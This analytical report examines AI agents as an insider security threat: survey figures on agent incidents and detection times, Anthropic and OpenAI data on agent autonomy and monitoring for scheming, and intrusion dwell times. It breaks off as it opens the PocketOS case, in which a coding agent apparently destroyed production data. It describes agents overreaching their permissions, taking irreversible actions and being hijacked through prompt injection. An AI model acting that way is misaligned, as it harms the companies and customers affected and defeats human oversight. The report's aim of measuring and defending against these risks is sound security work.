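| Threat | Likely trace | Who would see it | Usual shape of damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive permissions | Access rights that the agent never uses | Staff who administer accounts, before any incident | None alone; raises the ceiling for the others |
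| Prompt injection | Planted text, followed by a read or message the task did not need | An analyst who can compare the agent's prompts with its actions | One irreversible disclosure, or a steady leak |
| Stolen agent credentials | Use from an unfamiliar machine, or when the agent has no task | The identity or cloud team | Compounding, if one key leads to others |
| Compromised tools and packages | A changed component, then similar odd behaviour in several agents | Developers, the supplier or another customer | Compounding within a company, and repeated across many |
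| Shadow agents | Traffic to a model provider, unexplained bills, new access tokens | Network or finance staff, if they look | Steady, over a long exposure window |
| Overreach without an attacker | Permitted actions that go well beyond the request | The owner of the business process, or a customer | One irreversible action, or steady accumulation |

A company can find excess permissions and shadow agents before anything goes wrong, so it has good reason to deal with them early, even if it thinks prompt injection is more likely to cause an incident.

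To detect overreach, Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for work that goes far beyond what a task required. The practitioners they interviewed considered this one of the most useful signs. Activity at an inhuman pace was much less useful because it is easy to imitate. The study drew on 14 interviews and was mainly about what outside observers could detect. Its methods have not been tested against confirmed cases.

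Several rows also depend on logs that distinguish agents from people, and logs often don't. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026) reports that 53% of engineers in a Palo Alto Networks survey logged agents' actions under their own identities or personal tokens. When this happens, an investigator may find the trace but suspect the wrong party.

### Whether agents are a new kind of threat

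Some security chiefs see agents as a familiar problem. Companies already manage employees who may misuse legitimate access, make mistakes or fall for tricks, and service accounts that may have powerful keys nobody has changed for years. To do this, they limit access, assign an owner, separate duties and revoke keys. Many CISOs have extended this approach to agents. In a Trellix survey of 600 CISOs, 78% already included agents and other machine identities in their definition of insider risk, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). Companies that reported insider incidents attributed an average of 72% of them to people and 28% to AI or autonomous systems.

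The familiar measures should also work whether an agent makes an error, overreaches or is hijacked. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that agents with narrow, short-lived credentials "simply cannot access what they were never granted".

The other side points to agents' speed, scale and susceptibility to planted text. An agent can combine the speed of a program with the variety of a person's work, so monitoring designed for either one will work poorly on it. Speed alone is a weak argument, since ordinary programs have always been faster than people.

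Scale makes this worse because hundreds of copies of an agent can run under one credential. Those copies are likely to share a weakness, whereas employees react differently to the same deceptive message, and one of them may report it. Insider programmes also rely partly on people's fear of losing their jobs or going to prison, and companies have no comparable way to deter an agent.

Identity is another difference. Loukides, in O'Reilly's survey report, argues that login systems assume stable identities, an assumption that no longer holds when agents hand work to other agents. Trent stresses that an agent on an employee's device looks exactly like the employee to existing security tools. Felicis' *CISOs have budget for AI security* quotes Dustin Wilcox, the CISO at S&P Global, calling agents "a new class" of non-human identity.

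Felicis is an investor and has an incentive to present agents as a new class of threat, which new companies can sell products to address. Established vendors have an incentive to say their current products can cover agents. According to Trent, 44% of the CISOs in the Andreessen Horowitz survey look first to their existing security platform, and 21% look first to a vendor that specialises in AI.

The comparison between agents and insiders is more convincing for access than for monitoring. A narrow token limits an agent for the same reason that it limits an employee. The comparison fails when a company tries to recognise misbehaviour from activity alone, or assumes that a trusted agent will stay trustworthy after reading a stranger's email. Zeltser's respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had. They were least likely to have dedicated controls for the instructions,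 data and identities that agents depend on, which existing tools are probably least suited to protect.

### Why a ranking cannot give frequency or loss

A threat's rank depends on both how often it happens and how bad it is, and respondents may weigh the two differently. Suppose one threat costs a company £1,000 twenty times a year, while another costs £2 million once every twenty years. The average annual loss is £20,000 for the first and £100,000 for the second. A CISO could reasonably name either as the top concern, and readers could not tell from the ranking whether the choice reflected frequency or severity.

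How much a threat worries people depends only loosely on how often they encounter it. In O'Reilly's survey, 55% of respondents had encountered phishing messages written by AI, more than any other AI-enabled attack, but only about a quarter listed it as a top concern. Loukides suspects that familiarity explains this, since companies train staff against phishing and filters catch much of it. Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list* (2026) covers a PwC survey that asked about preparedness. Half of the security and technology executives put attacks on AI systems among their five largest gaps, though this doesn't show how often such attacks happen.

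OWASP's list for language-model applications shows how opinion differed from incident records. Voters ranked misinformation, meaning false but believable output, near the bottom, while the incident data placed it near the top. Prompt injection stayed first even though the databases held few incidents of it. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the public record.

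That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed. Strong defences also seem unlikely to be the whole explanation, since only 16% of the 70 respondents to BCG's question on AI controls used prompt injection detection. Model developers may, however, block some attacks before they reach a company.

Adding incident data does not fully solve the problem either. OWASP drew its 6,639 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Vulnerability databases record flaws whether or not anyone exploited them, so a flaw like EchoLeak can count as an incident even without a victim. The categories also overlap. If planted text makes an over-privileged agent misuse a tool, the case could fit any of OWASP's first three agentic entries, and the choice affects which threat appears most common.

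## What security leaders report in surveys

Most published figures on how often agents misbehave, and how long companies take to notice, come from surveys of security managers and executives about their own companies. A firm that sells agent security usually pays for these surveys. The answers are useful because companies seldom publish their incident logs. But writers often repeat the results without saying what the question was or who was surveyed, and sometimes credit them to the wrong company.

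### Who asked whom

The Cloud Security Alliance ran two of the main surveys and published the results. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, commissioned the first. *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) and *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) report its results. Token Security, which sells tools for managing software accounts, commissioned the second. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports its results, and the announcement, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), describes its method. Both sponsors paid for the work and helped write the questions.

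Netskope, a network and cloud security company, supported Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026). Okta and Akeyless, which both sell identity software, published their own surveys, *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) and *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026). CIO Dive (2026) carried an announcement from Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents. The figures for Kiteworks, which sells data access controls, come from a TechInformed article by its CISO, Frank Balonis.

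Global Security Mag's *New Cequence & EMA Research* gives more results from Cequence's work with the research firm EMA than the previous section covered. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026) covers a survey by 1Password. Unlike the other sponsors, VentureBeat, which published *The agent security gap*, is a technology news site with no security product to sell.

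| Survey | Who answered | Fieldwork | Asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | Security incident involving an agent in the past year; time to detect and respond; confidence in detecting agent-specific threats | 47% had one; 58% said five hours or longer; 16% had high confidence |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security | 418 respondents | January 2026 | Agent-related incident in the past year; confidence in visibility | 65% had one; 68% had high confidence |
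| Trellix, in Help Net Security | 600 CISOs at companies with over 1,000 employees | Reported October 2026 | Insider incident linked to an agent or other autonomous system; hours to detect and respond to any insider incident | 95% had one; about seven hours, then eight |
| Cybersecurity Insiders for Netskope | 1,253 security and IT professionals | Early 2026 | Ability to prevent a risky agent action beforehand | 9% yes; 24% for some actions; 35% would see it only in logs; 32% have no visibility |
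| Kiteworks, in TechInformed | Not given | Not given | Ability to terminate a misbehaving agent quickly | About 60% cannot |
| Okta | 306 CISOs and other security executives | Finalised June 2026 | Time to revoke an agent's access; ability to identify all agents | 26% minutes, 55% hours, 5% cannot identify or stop it; 47% confident |
| Gravitee, in CIO Dive | 919 participants, and separately 750 technology executives | December 2025 for the executives | Experienced or suspected security or data privacy incident in 12 months | 88% |
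| Akeyless | 400 IT and security leaders in the US and UK | Published May 2026 | Time to detect a compromised agent, then to contain and remediate | 14 hours on average, then nearly a week |
| VentureBeat | 107 people at companies with over 100 employees | June 2026 | Confirmed agent incident or near-miss | 18% confirmed; a further 36% near-miss |
| Cequence and EMA, in Global Security Mag | Security and IT leaders | Reported September 2026 | Agent action outside its intended scope; time to contain one | 65%, near-misses included; 32% minutes, 55% hours |
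| 1Password, in Help Net Security | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms | May and June 2026 | Incident tied to non-human accounts with too much access | 33% of developers who use agents |

The Gravitee sample sizes come from Shadow AI Watch, a secondary site.

These results are imprecise even when the sample is large. Cybersecurity Insiders' margin of error of 2.8 points correctly reflects chance variation among 1,253 people, but it doesn't account for how people who agree to answer a questionnaire about AI security may differ from those who don't. VentureBeat is more candid about this limitation, calling its sample self-selected and "a directional signal rather than a precise measurement".

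### Hours to detect an agent

Trellix's figures of seven hours to detect and eight to respond cover insider incidents of every kind, not just those involving AI agents. AI or autonomous systems accounted for only 28% of these incidents at the average company.

This leaves the figure for agents almost open. Let $p$ be the average detection time for incidents caused by people and $a$ the average for those caused by AI systems. If the 28% share holds across all the incidents together, then

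$$0.72\,p + 0.28\,a = 7$$

AI incidents take about 12 hours to detect if companies detect human incidents in five hours, but about four and a half if human incidents take eight. Seventy-nine per cent of the CISOs said that AI makes insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. This supports the 12-hour estimate only weakly, because investigation mostly comes after detection.

The Akeyless survey did ask about agents. Akeyless' *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* (2026) says that organisations "estimate" the 14 hours, so the figure is a recollection or a guess rather than a measured time. It also concerns a *compromised* agent, so it may not hold for an agent that overreaches without being compromised.

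The "nearly a week" that follows covers both containment and repair. A company could revoke the agent's key within an hour, then spend six days working out what leaked. Adding the week to the 14 hours would therefore overstate the exposure window, possibly by a lot.

An average also doesn't show how much detection times vary between companies. If nine out of ten companies detect a compromised agent in four hours and the tenth takes 104 hours, the average is 14 hours, though none of them took 14 hours.

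In the survey for Zenity, 58% said detection and response take five hours or longer, while only 47% reported an agent incident in the past year. The published summary doesn't make clear whether the 58% refers to the whole sample or only to people who had an incident. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 11% of respondents gave a time without a recent incident to base it on. If the 58% covers only people who had an incident, it is based on about 120 answers.

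All of these figures leave out incidents that nobody noticed. Suppose a company detects four incidents after ten hours each and misses a fifth for three months. It will truthfully report an average detection time of ten hours until it finds the fifth, which raises the average to about 440 hours.

Some respondents probably had no records from which to work out a time, so any figure they gave in hours would have been a guess. A network administrator in the 1Password survey described an outage caused by an agent using an expired credential, and said that tracing it "took forever" because audit trails for non-human accounts were "basically nonexistent".

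Together, the three surveys suggest that detection commonly takes hours. The surveys aren't precise enough to distinguish five hours from 15. In the retailer's steady leak, 82 records would be lost in five hours and 245 in 15. Measured detection times, covered in the next section, are a better guide.

### Whether anyone can stop the agent

Cybersecurity Insiders asked whether a company could prevent a risky action, such as an agent deleting a code repository, before it took effect, and 67% could not block anything in advance. The report gives that figure much less prominence than a key finding its data don't support, that 91% of organisations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. The 91% includes the 24% who can block some actions beforehand and the 32% with no visibility, who may never discover the action at all.

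It also claims that fewer than one in ten organisations *running* agents can stop such an action. But in another question, 34% of respondents said their companies used agents only in experiments, and 10% said they prohibited them. Only 33% had agents in approved production use, and 23% reported use that IT did not know about. If the whole sample answered the question about prevention, some of those with no visibility may have had few or no agents to monitor. At most 27% of the companies with approved production agents could stop a risky action, and that assumes every company with full prevention was in that group.

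Kiteworks and Okta report very different figures on stopping a misbehaving agent, mostly because the Kiteworks figure is about stopping it quickly. Balonis writes that six in ten organisations cannot terminate an agent quickly, but doesn't define "quickly". In Okta's survey, only 5% cannot identify or stop one. Okta also found that 26% can revoke an agent's access in minutes, so 74% either need longer or cannot do it. Similarly, Cequence found that 32% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automated means.

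Balonis adds that 63% cannot hold an agent to a stated purpose and 55% cannot cut it off from the wider network, but 56% to 59% have measures such as monitoring and human review. He concludes that companies have bought the means to watch agents before the means to stop them. VentureBeat found a similar gap for isolation. Only 30% of its respondents isolate their highest-risk agents, while 47% observe what agents do and 49% enforce limited permissions while agents run.

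That 49% is higher than the other surveys suggest. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 34% of companies in the Cequence survey check an agent's authorisation when it tries to act. VentureBeat's respondents came mainly from mid-sized companies and may be keener on agent security than most. The two questions also differ, since a company can enforce permissions at runtime even if nobody has reviewed them for a year.

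None of these answers comes from a drill. A CISO who says "minutes" may mean the time to click a button in an account console, leaving out the time to find out which agent is responsible and whether other systems, such as payroll, use the same credential. Okta's results give some reason to doubt the answers. Okta asked companies to rate their maturity, and described the top level as having automated, real-time access controls and continuous monitoring. Of the companies that chose this level, 50% said they could revoke an agent's access in minutes, compared with an average of 26%. Okta presents this as a benefit of maturity, but it also means that half of the companies claiming real-time controls need longer than minutes to revoke access.

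### Why incident rates run from 47% to 95%

The 47% comes from the survey for Zenity and the 95% from Trellix. A few results fall outside this range. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), which the data-security company Rubrik supported, reports that 98% of organisations have had a disruptive agent-related incident.

Much of the variation comes from how surveys define an incident. Several surveys included questions about both milder and more serious events for the same respondents, so they show how much the definition alone can change the results.

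| Survey | Narrower definition | Broader definition |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Confirmed incident: 18% | Incident or near-miss: 54% |
| Global Security Mag, on Cequence | Out-of-scope action with measurable business impact: 29% | The same, or a near-miss: 65% |
| Help Net Security, on 1Password's developers | Breach or incident tied to an account with too much access: 33% | Any unintended consequence, including inaccurate output: nearly 75% |

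In each case, the broader definition adds at least 36 points, which is most of the gap between 47% and 95%. Gravitee's definition includes suspected incidents and covers data privacy as well as security. Trellix counted any insider incident with a link to an AI system, however minor.

Zenity's chief executive, Ben Kliger, said that scope violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations". The survey found that agents exceeded their permissions "occasionally or sometimes" at 53% of organizations, and 8% of respondents said this never happened. Kliger's figure appears to include everyone who did not answer "never", which would stretch "routine" to cover "rarely" and "don't know".

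The Cloud Security Alliance's two surveys are the nearest thing to a test of how much wording matters. They came out within about four months of each other and gave rates of 47% and 65%. With samples of this size, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than seven points. The first survey covered *security* incidents, while the second covered agent-related incidents, whose effects included operational disruption as well as exposed data. The mix of respondents may also have changed, so wording can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, but a real rise of 18 points in that time seems unlikely.

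Company size matters as well, because nearly every survey counts companies with *at least one* incident. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per year of causing a reported incident, independently of the others. A company with $n$ agents then has at least one incident with probability $1 - 0.99^n$, which is 47% for 63 agents and 95% for 300. Differences in the number of agents could therefore produce the whole range of survey results, even if every agent were equally risky. In VentureBeat's sample, 49% of companies with up to 1,000 employees had an incident or near-miss, compared with 63% of larger ones. Trellix surveyed only companies with more than 1,000 employees, and 98% of them had an insider incident of some kind. When incidents are this common, most companies could find one that involved an AI system.

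Respondents may also not know whether an agent caused an incident. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) describes a survey of 300 enterprise leaders by the security vendor Arkose Labs, in which only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident. The other leaders' companies may overlook incidents that agents caused or blame agents for incidents they didn't cause. A widely quoted 97% from the same survey is the share who *expect* a material security or fraud incident driven by agents within a year, so it does not belong in a list of incident rates.

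Sponsors have an interest in the results, but vendor-funded surveys don't consistently report higher or lower figures. Vendors paid for the surveys behind both the 47% and the 95%, and VentureBeat's 54% falls between them. Sponsors seem more likely to influence which questions get asked and which number goes in the headline. Akeyless, which sells short-lived credentials, asked about long-lived ones. Netskope sells inline enforcement, and the report it supported rounds the answers on prevention in the most alarming direction. Sponsors may also have left surveys that found little trouble unpublished, but these are hard to count.

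### One figure credited to three companies

The 88% incident rate is often attributed to VentureBeat but appears to come from Gravitee. In April 2026, VentureBeat quoted the figure, crediting Gravitee, in an article about its own survey of 108 companies. Claw Times then listed it among VentureBeat's own headline findings. *Your Agents Are Already Out of Bounds* attributed it to Akeyless, whose announcement and article about its own survey don't include the figure. No-Code IRL's *54% of Enterprises Have Already Had an AI Agent Security Incident* wrongly credited VentureBeat's 54% figure to Gravitee.

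The 88% rate comes from a single survey, whose question included suspected incidents. Someone who reads three of these pages could reasonably conclude that three surveys had found it independently.

### Confident executives and what others can see

Gravitee also reports that 82% of executives say their policies protect them from unauthorised agent actions, while only 21% of companies can see what their agents are doing as they run. Accounts differ on who answered each question, so it is unclear whether this popular contrast shows overconfident executives and better-informed practitioners, as writers present it.

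VentureBeat's April article attributes both numbers to one survey of 919 executives and practitioners. According to Shadow AI Watch, the executive-level data came from a separate survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents. If so, different people answered the two questions, and nobody can tell how many of the confident executives work at companies without visibility. The AIUC-1 briefing, as Help Net Security reported it, also gives a figure of 21%, but as the share of *executives* with complete visibility into agents' permissions, tool use or data access. If this is the same finding, most of the executives knew they lacked complete visibility.

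Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found that 90% of executives were confident of their visibility into AI tools, while 52% of employees admitted to using such tools without approval. The comparison is weak because the figures come from different groups, and some of those executives may be right about their own companies. The questions also cover AI tools in general rather than agents specifically.

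Surveys are more informative when they ask the same people both questions. In the survey for Token Security, 68% had high confidence in their visibility and 82% had discovered shadow agents during the past year. These shares add up to 150%, so at least half of the respondents were in both groups. Finding a shadow agent may be a sign that visibility is working, so this overlap doesn't necessarily mean their confidence was misplaced. The confidence reported in the Cequence survey is harder to justify. If 94% were confident that their agents had no excess access and 33% enforced least privilege, then at least 61% were confident without enforcing it.

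Respondents seem much less confident when the question is more concrete. Cequence found 92% confident in their governance frameworks, and Gravitee found 82% of executives confident in their policies. In Token Security's survey, 68% were confident in their visibility, while 47% of CISOs in Okta's survey were confident they could identify all their agents. In the survey for Zenity, 16% had high confidence in detecting threats specific to agents, and only 7% of Akeyless's respondents believed their controls would stop a compromised agent. The samples and wording differ too much to place these figures on a single scale, but it makes sense that people would be more confident in a written policy than in what their controls will achieve.

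Security chiefs also seem less complacent than the popular contrast implies. More than half of Okta's respondents did not claim to know where all their agents were, and 63% of Trellix's CISOs said they could not see enough of how employees use AI tools.

### What survives, and what nobody measured

The best-supported finding is that most companies cannot stop a misbehaving agent within minutes. Okta puts the share at 74%, Cequence at 68% and Kiteworks at roughly 60%, though they surveyed different groups and asked different questions. All three sell products that would help, but even if leading questions had inflated each figure by 15 points, between 45% and 59% of companies would still lack this ability. Companies that say they have it but have not tested it are probably overestimating themselves, which would make the reported figures too low.

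Agent incidents are also no longer rare. Even under the strictest definitions, the surveys found rates of 18%, 29% and 33%. These figures are not good estimates for companies in general, and they don't measure the risk from a single agent.

VentureBeat's most practical finding is less certain. Of the 74 companies where agents shared credentials, 47 (64%) had an incident or near-miss, compared with nine of the 22 (41%) where every agent had its own limited identity. VentureBeat writes that the difference "suggests significance", but the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 46 percentage points, so the result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance. Fleet size could also explain part of the difference, because a company with many agents has more chances both to share a credential and to have an incident.

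None of the surveys here collected timestamps from real incidents. A questionnaire could ask respondents to open the ticket for their latest agent incident and copy the times of the first unauthorised action, the alert, recognition of the incident and containment. Even 50 such records would be better evidence about exposure windows than another thousand estimates.

The surveys also lack a usable denominator. Comparing one company's agents with another's would require the number of incidents per agent, or per million actions, and a record of how much harm each incident did. Each survey is a snapshot, so none can show whether a control reduced incidents. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads the Stanford lab that contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, told Help Net Security that the field was "too nascent" for that kind of controlled comparison.

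Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports that 70% of organisations let agents act without human sign-off, but only 49% can audit every action an agent takes. The rest may not have the records to answer surveys about agent incidents accurately, since they could not reliably date an agent's first unauthorised action.

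## Measurements from systems in use

Logs and case files can show what happened without relying on managers' memories, as surveys do. AI developers have published usage data on their own agents, which give some idea of how long an agent works before a person checks on it. For how long a stealthy intruder goes undetected, security firms have published timings from ordinary break-ins that give a rough idea.

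### How long coding agents run before a person looks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed the turns of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

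At the rate of 163 actions an hour used earlier, an agent can take about two actions in a 45-second turn and about 120 in a 45-minute turn. Only about one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes, but a company whose developers start 20,000 turns a day would still have about 20 that long.

Turn length is a poor estimate of the exposure window. A user watching the whole turn may stop the agent at the first wrong step, but if the user looks only at the finished program, an unauthorised change made in the first minute could go unnoticed for weeks. An agent that starts whenever a ticket arrives, like the retailer's, may have no user waiting for it.

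Supervision also changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without approving individual steps in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in. That seems plausible, though experienced users may instead be taking on harder tasks. Either way, they rely more on detecting a bad action after it has begun and less on preventing it.

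Anthropic also had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single requests by a model to use a tool) from customers who build their own software on its models. About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible.

The 73% figure for human involvement is probably too high. When staff checked Claude's classifications, those that said nobody was involved were nearly always right, but some that said a person was involved were wrong. However, Anthropic could not see any review that its customers carried out later, so the figure may also miss some human involvement. People were involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest.

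The 0.8% figure depends heavily on what the agents were doing. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and a programmer can usually undo an edit. Sampling by call also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and the retailer's support agent sends one for every ticket. Even at 0.8%, an agent taking 163 actions an hour would do something irreversible every 46 minutes on average, though most of those actions would be authorised.

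Anthropic can't reliably link its customers' calls into sessions or tell real work from tests. The sample therefore shows the kinds of actions that agents take, but not how long any misbehavior lasted. It also covers only one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, and use may have changed since. In a later analysis of sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

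### What OpenAI's monitor flagged

OpenAI monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. According to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitoring system covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's steps on a task) in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety and security teams. Many of these came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious signs such as coherent scheming.

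If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the system raised a moderate alert for at most one trajectory in 20,000. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. The poor detector in the earlier example raised one false alarm for every 100 actions, so OpenAI's figures are encouraging evidence that a company can monitor agents on a large scale without overwhelming its analysts.

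It is harder to know how much the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, along with others they had not. But employees can't report misbehaviour they don't notice, which is the kind that matters most here. A stronger test would plant a known number of cases and count how many the monitor caught.

The absence of top-severity alerts in 20 million trajectories needs the same caution. If the monitor would have caught every such case, the true rate is below about one in 6.7 million, with 95% confidence, but the absence of alerts is no evidence of a low rate if the monitor can't recognise the behaviour.

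The monitor reviewed trajectories after the agents had acted. OpenAI says lower latency would make the system more valuable and could eventually let it check actions before the agents take them. Most companies would probably do worse than OpenAI, which builds the models, runs the agents and employs specialists to read the alerts.

### How long intruders stay and how fast they move

Investigators have much better data on how long ordinary break-ins go undetected. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder is present before detection. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, operatives who take remote jobs at foreign companies. Both kinds of case had a median of 122 days.

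Companies found the first evidence of an intruder themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. An outside party told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%.

Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) also counts from the start of an attack to its detection, but its median is only three days. It draws on 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84% of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. The median was five days for cases handled by Sophos' incident response teams and two days for customers whose systems Sophos already monitored. This difference is consistent with monitoring speeding up detection, though companies that pay for monitoring may also be better defended in other ways.

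IBM's annual breach study gives far longer times, with a mean of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it (SecureWorld, *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, 2026). The figures come from a survey of 602 organisations that had suffered an incident (Alston Privacy, 2026), so they may be less exact than times investigators reconstruct from evidence.

Other measurements track how fast attackers move. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and its move to a second system. For criminal groups this averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Mandiant measures how soon one criminal group passes its access to another. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, but these handoffs appeared in only 9% of investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are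 handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, dwell time | Intruder arrives | Anyone detects the intruder | Median 14 days |
| Sophos, dwell time | Attack begins | Anyone detects the attack | Median 3 days |
| SecureWorld, on IBM | Breach begins | Company identifies the breach, then contains it | Mean 183 days, then 64 |
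| CrowdStrike, breakout time | Intruder gains access | Intruder reaches a second system | Average 29 minutes |
| Mandiant, hand-off | First group gains access | Second group receives access | Median 22 seconds |

These numbers can't be meaningfully averaged, because breakout and hand-off times measure how fast attackers progress and dwell time measures how long defenders take to notice them. Even the detection figures can't be combined, because a few breaches that last for years raise IBM's mean but hardly move a median. IBM's figure may also cover more than the exposure window as defined here, which ends before services are restored. In the 2025 edition, the time to contain a breach included that restoration, according to Security Today's *India records highest average cost of a data breach*.

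The mix of cases can change a median even if no company catches intruders faster. Sophos's median fell from four days to two in 2024, which The Iskandarian attributes largely to Sophos adding cases from customers it monitored. Mandiant's rise to 14 days reflects more espionage cases, so it doesn't show that companies became worse at catching the same intruders.

Missing logs make dwell times look shorter than they are. In Mandiant's cases involving one stealthy tool, BRICKSTORM, dwell time averaged 393 days, while companies commonly keep logs for 90 days. An investigator who has only 90 days of logs may be unable to show that the intruder arrived earlier. Sophos found that some firewalls kept logs for seven days by default, and others for 24 hours. Like the surveys, dwell-time figures leave out any intruder nobody found.

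Breaches lasting over 200 days also cost more, averaging $5.65 million compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). A breach that spreads across many systems takes longer to find and repair, and would be expensive even if the company noticed it quickly, so the $1.33 million difference can't be attributed to delay alone.

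### What AI changed in Sophos's cases

In the year to October 2025, Sophos's responders verified one case of an attacker using generative AI, a deepfake video that the target reported before it caused any harm. Attackers otherwise used much the same tools and methods as before.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes an attacker who, in May, ran about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network to write and test malicious software. The work took days instead of weeks, and the attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data. Sophos concludes that AI has sped up familiar attacks, but that evidence of entirely new kinds remains limited.

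Sophos could prove the use of AI only because the attacker left the development tools on a device its analysts could examine. The company thinks AI-assisted attacks are more common than any security vendor can show. The fact that only one case was verified the previous year is therefore weak evidence that attackers were barely using AI.

AI has also helped defenders, though unevenly. Sophos says reasoning models can cut hours of investigation to minutes for known attack patterns. The customer may then need a change ticket, a maintenance window and up to 48 hours to carry out the fix. If AI cuts recognition from four hours to ten minutes but containment still takes 48 hours, the exposure window shrinks by only about 7%. Sophos sells investigation services, so its admission that faster investigation often doesn't speed up the response is fairly credible.

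### What carries over to companies' own agents

The North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's data may be the closest human counterpart to a misbehaving agent. They have real jobs and valid credentials, and much of what they do is ordinary work. They went undetected for a median of 122 days, which suggests that the overall figure of 14 days may be too optimistic for an agent whose actions all look permitted. The comparison is imperfect because these workers hide on purpose. An agent that makes an error has no reason to hide it, and a customer it wrongly charges may complain within the hour.

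Ransomware also lowers the dwell times for ordinary intrusions, because attackers who want money eventually announce themselves. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers. An agent that quietly overreaches doesn't notify the company, which has to find it some other way.

The speed figures are more worrying for agents whose access can grow. In Sophos's cases, attackers took a median of 3.4 hours to target Active Directory, the system that controls accounts and permissions on many Windows networks, while detection took a median of three days. A company that took that long to detect a hijacked agent would probably be too late to stop it from gaining wider access. Sophos's testers found that an AI agent cut their survey of Active Directory from three days to three hours, although they spent more time building safety limits than running the test.

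In Sophos's cases, attackers stole data about 79 hours after the attack began and less than two hours before detection. The theft itself, or the ransomware that followed it, may have triggered detection. If so, defenders would need to catch a signal from the three quieter days before the theft to prevent it.

An agent with broad access may not need to move between systems. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes, and notes that such groups can reach sensitive data without moving to another system. Breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move to another system, doesn't capture such a theft and would also miss a hijacked support agent that reads the customer database with the access it already has.

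The same report has the closest thing to telemetry on agents inside companies. AI agents triggered detection leads, signs of activity that may deserve a closer look, at 2.5 times the rate that people did. This is weak evidence of misbehaviour, because CrowdStrike's hunters handle more than 14 million leads a day but send customers only about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads. Agents may trigger more leads because they do more, or because tools designed around people flag their normal work as unusual. The ratio also doesn't show how long detection took or separate a company's own agents from an attacker's.

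There appears to be no public dataset on how long companies take to detect misbehavior by agents they run themselves. Model providers would struggle to produce one because they see individual requests, while the consequences appear in a customer's payment system or database. Incident response firms are better placed because they already reconstruct when an intrusion began and when somebody noticed it. They could report cases caused by a client's own agent as a separate category.

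## Incidents with companies' own agents

Without such a dataset, the best evidence on how a company's own agent does harm, and how soon anyone notices, comes from individual cases. Most became public because a customer complained or an employee talked to a journalist, so the timelines are incomplete. The most detailed account comes from PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking.

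### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Jer Crane, the company's founder, describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

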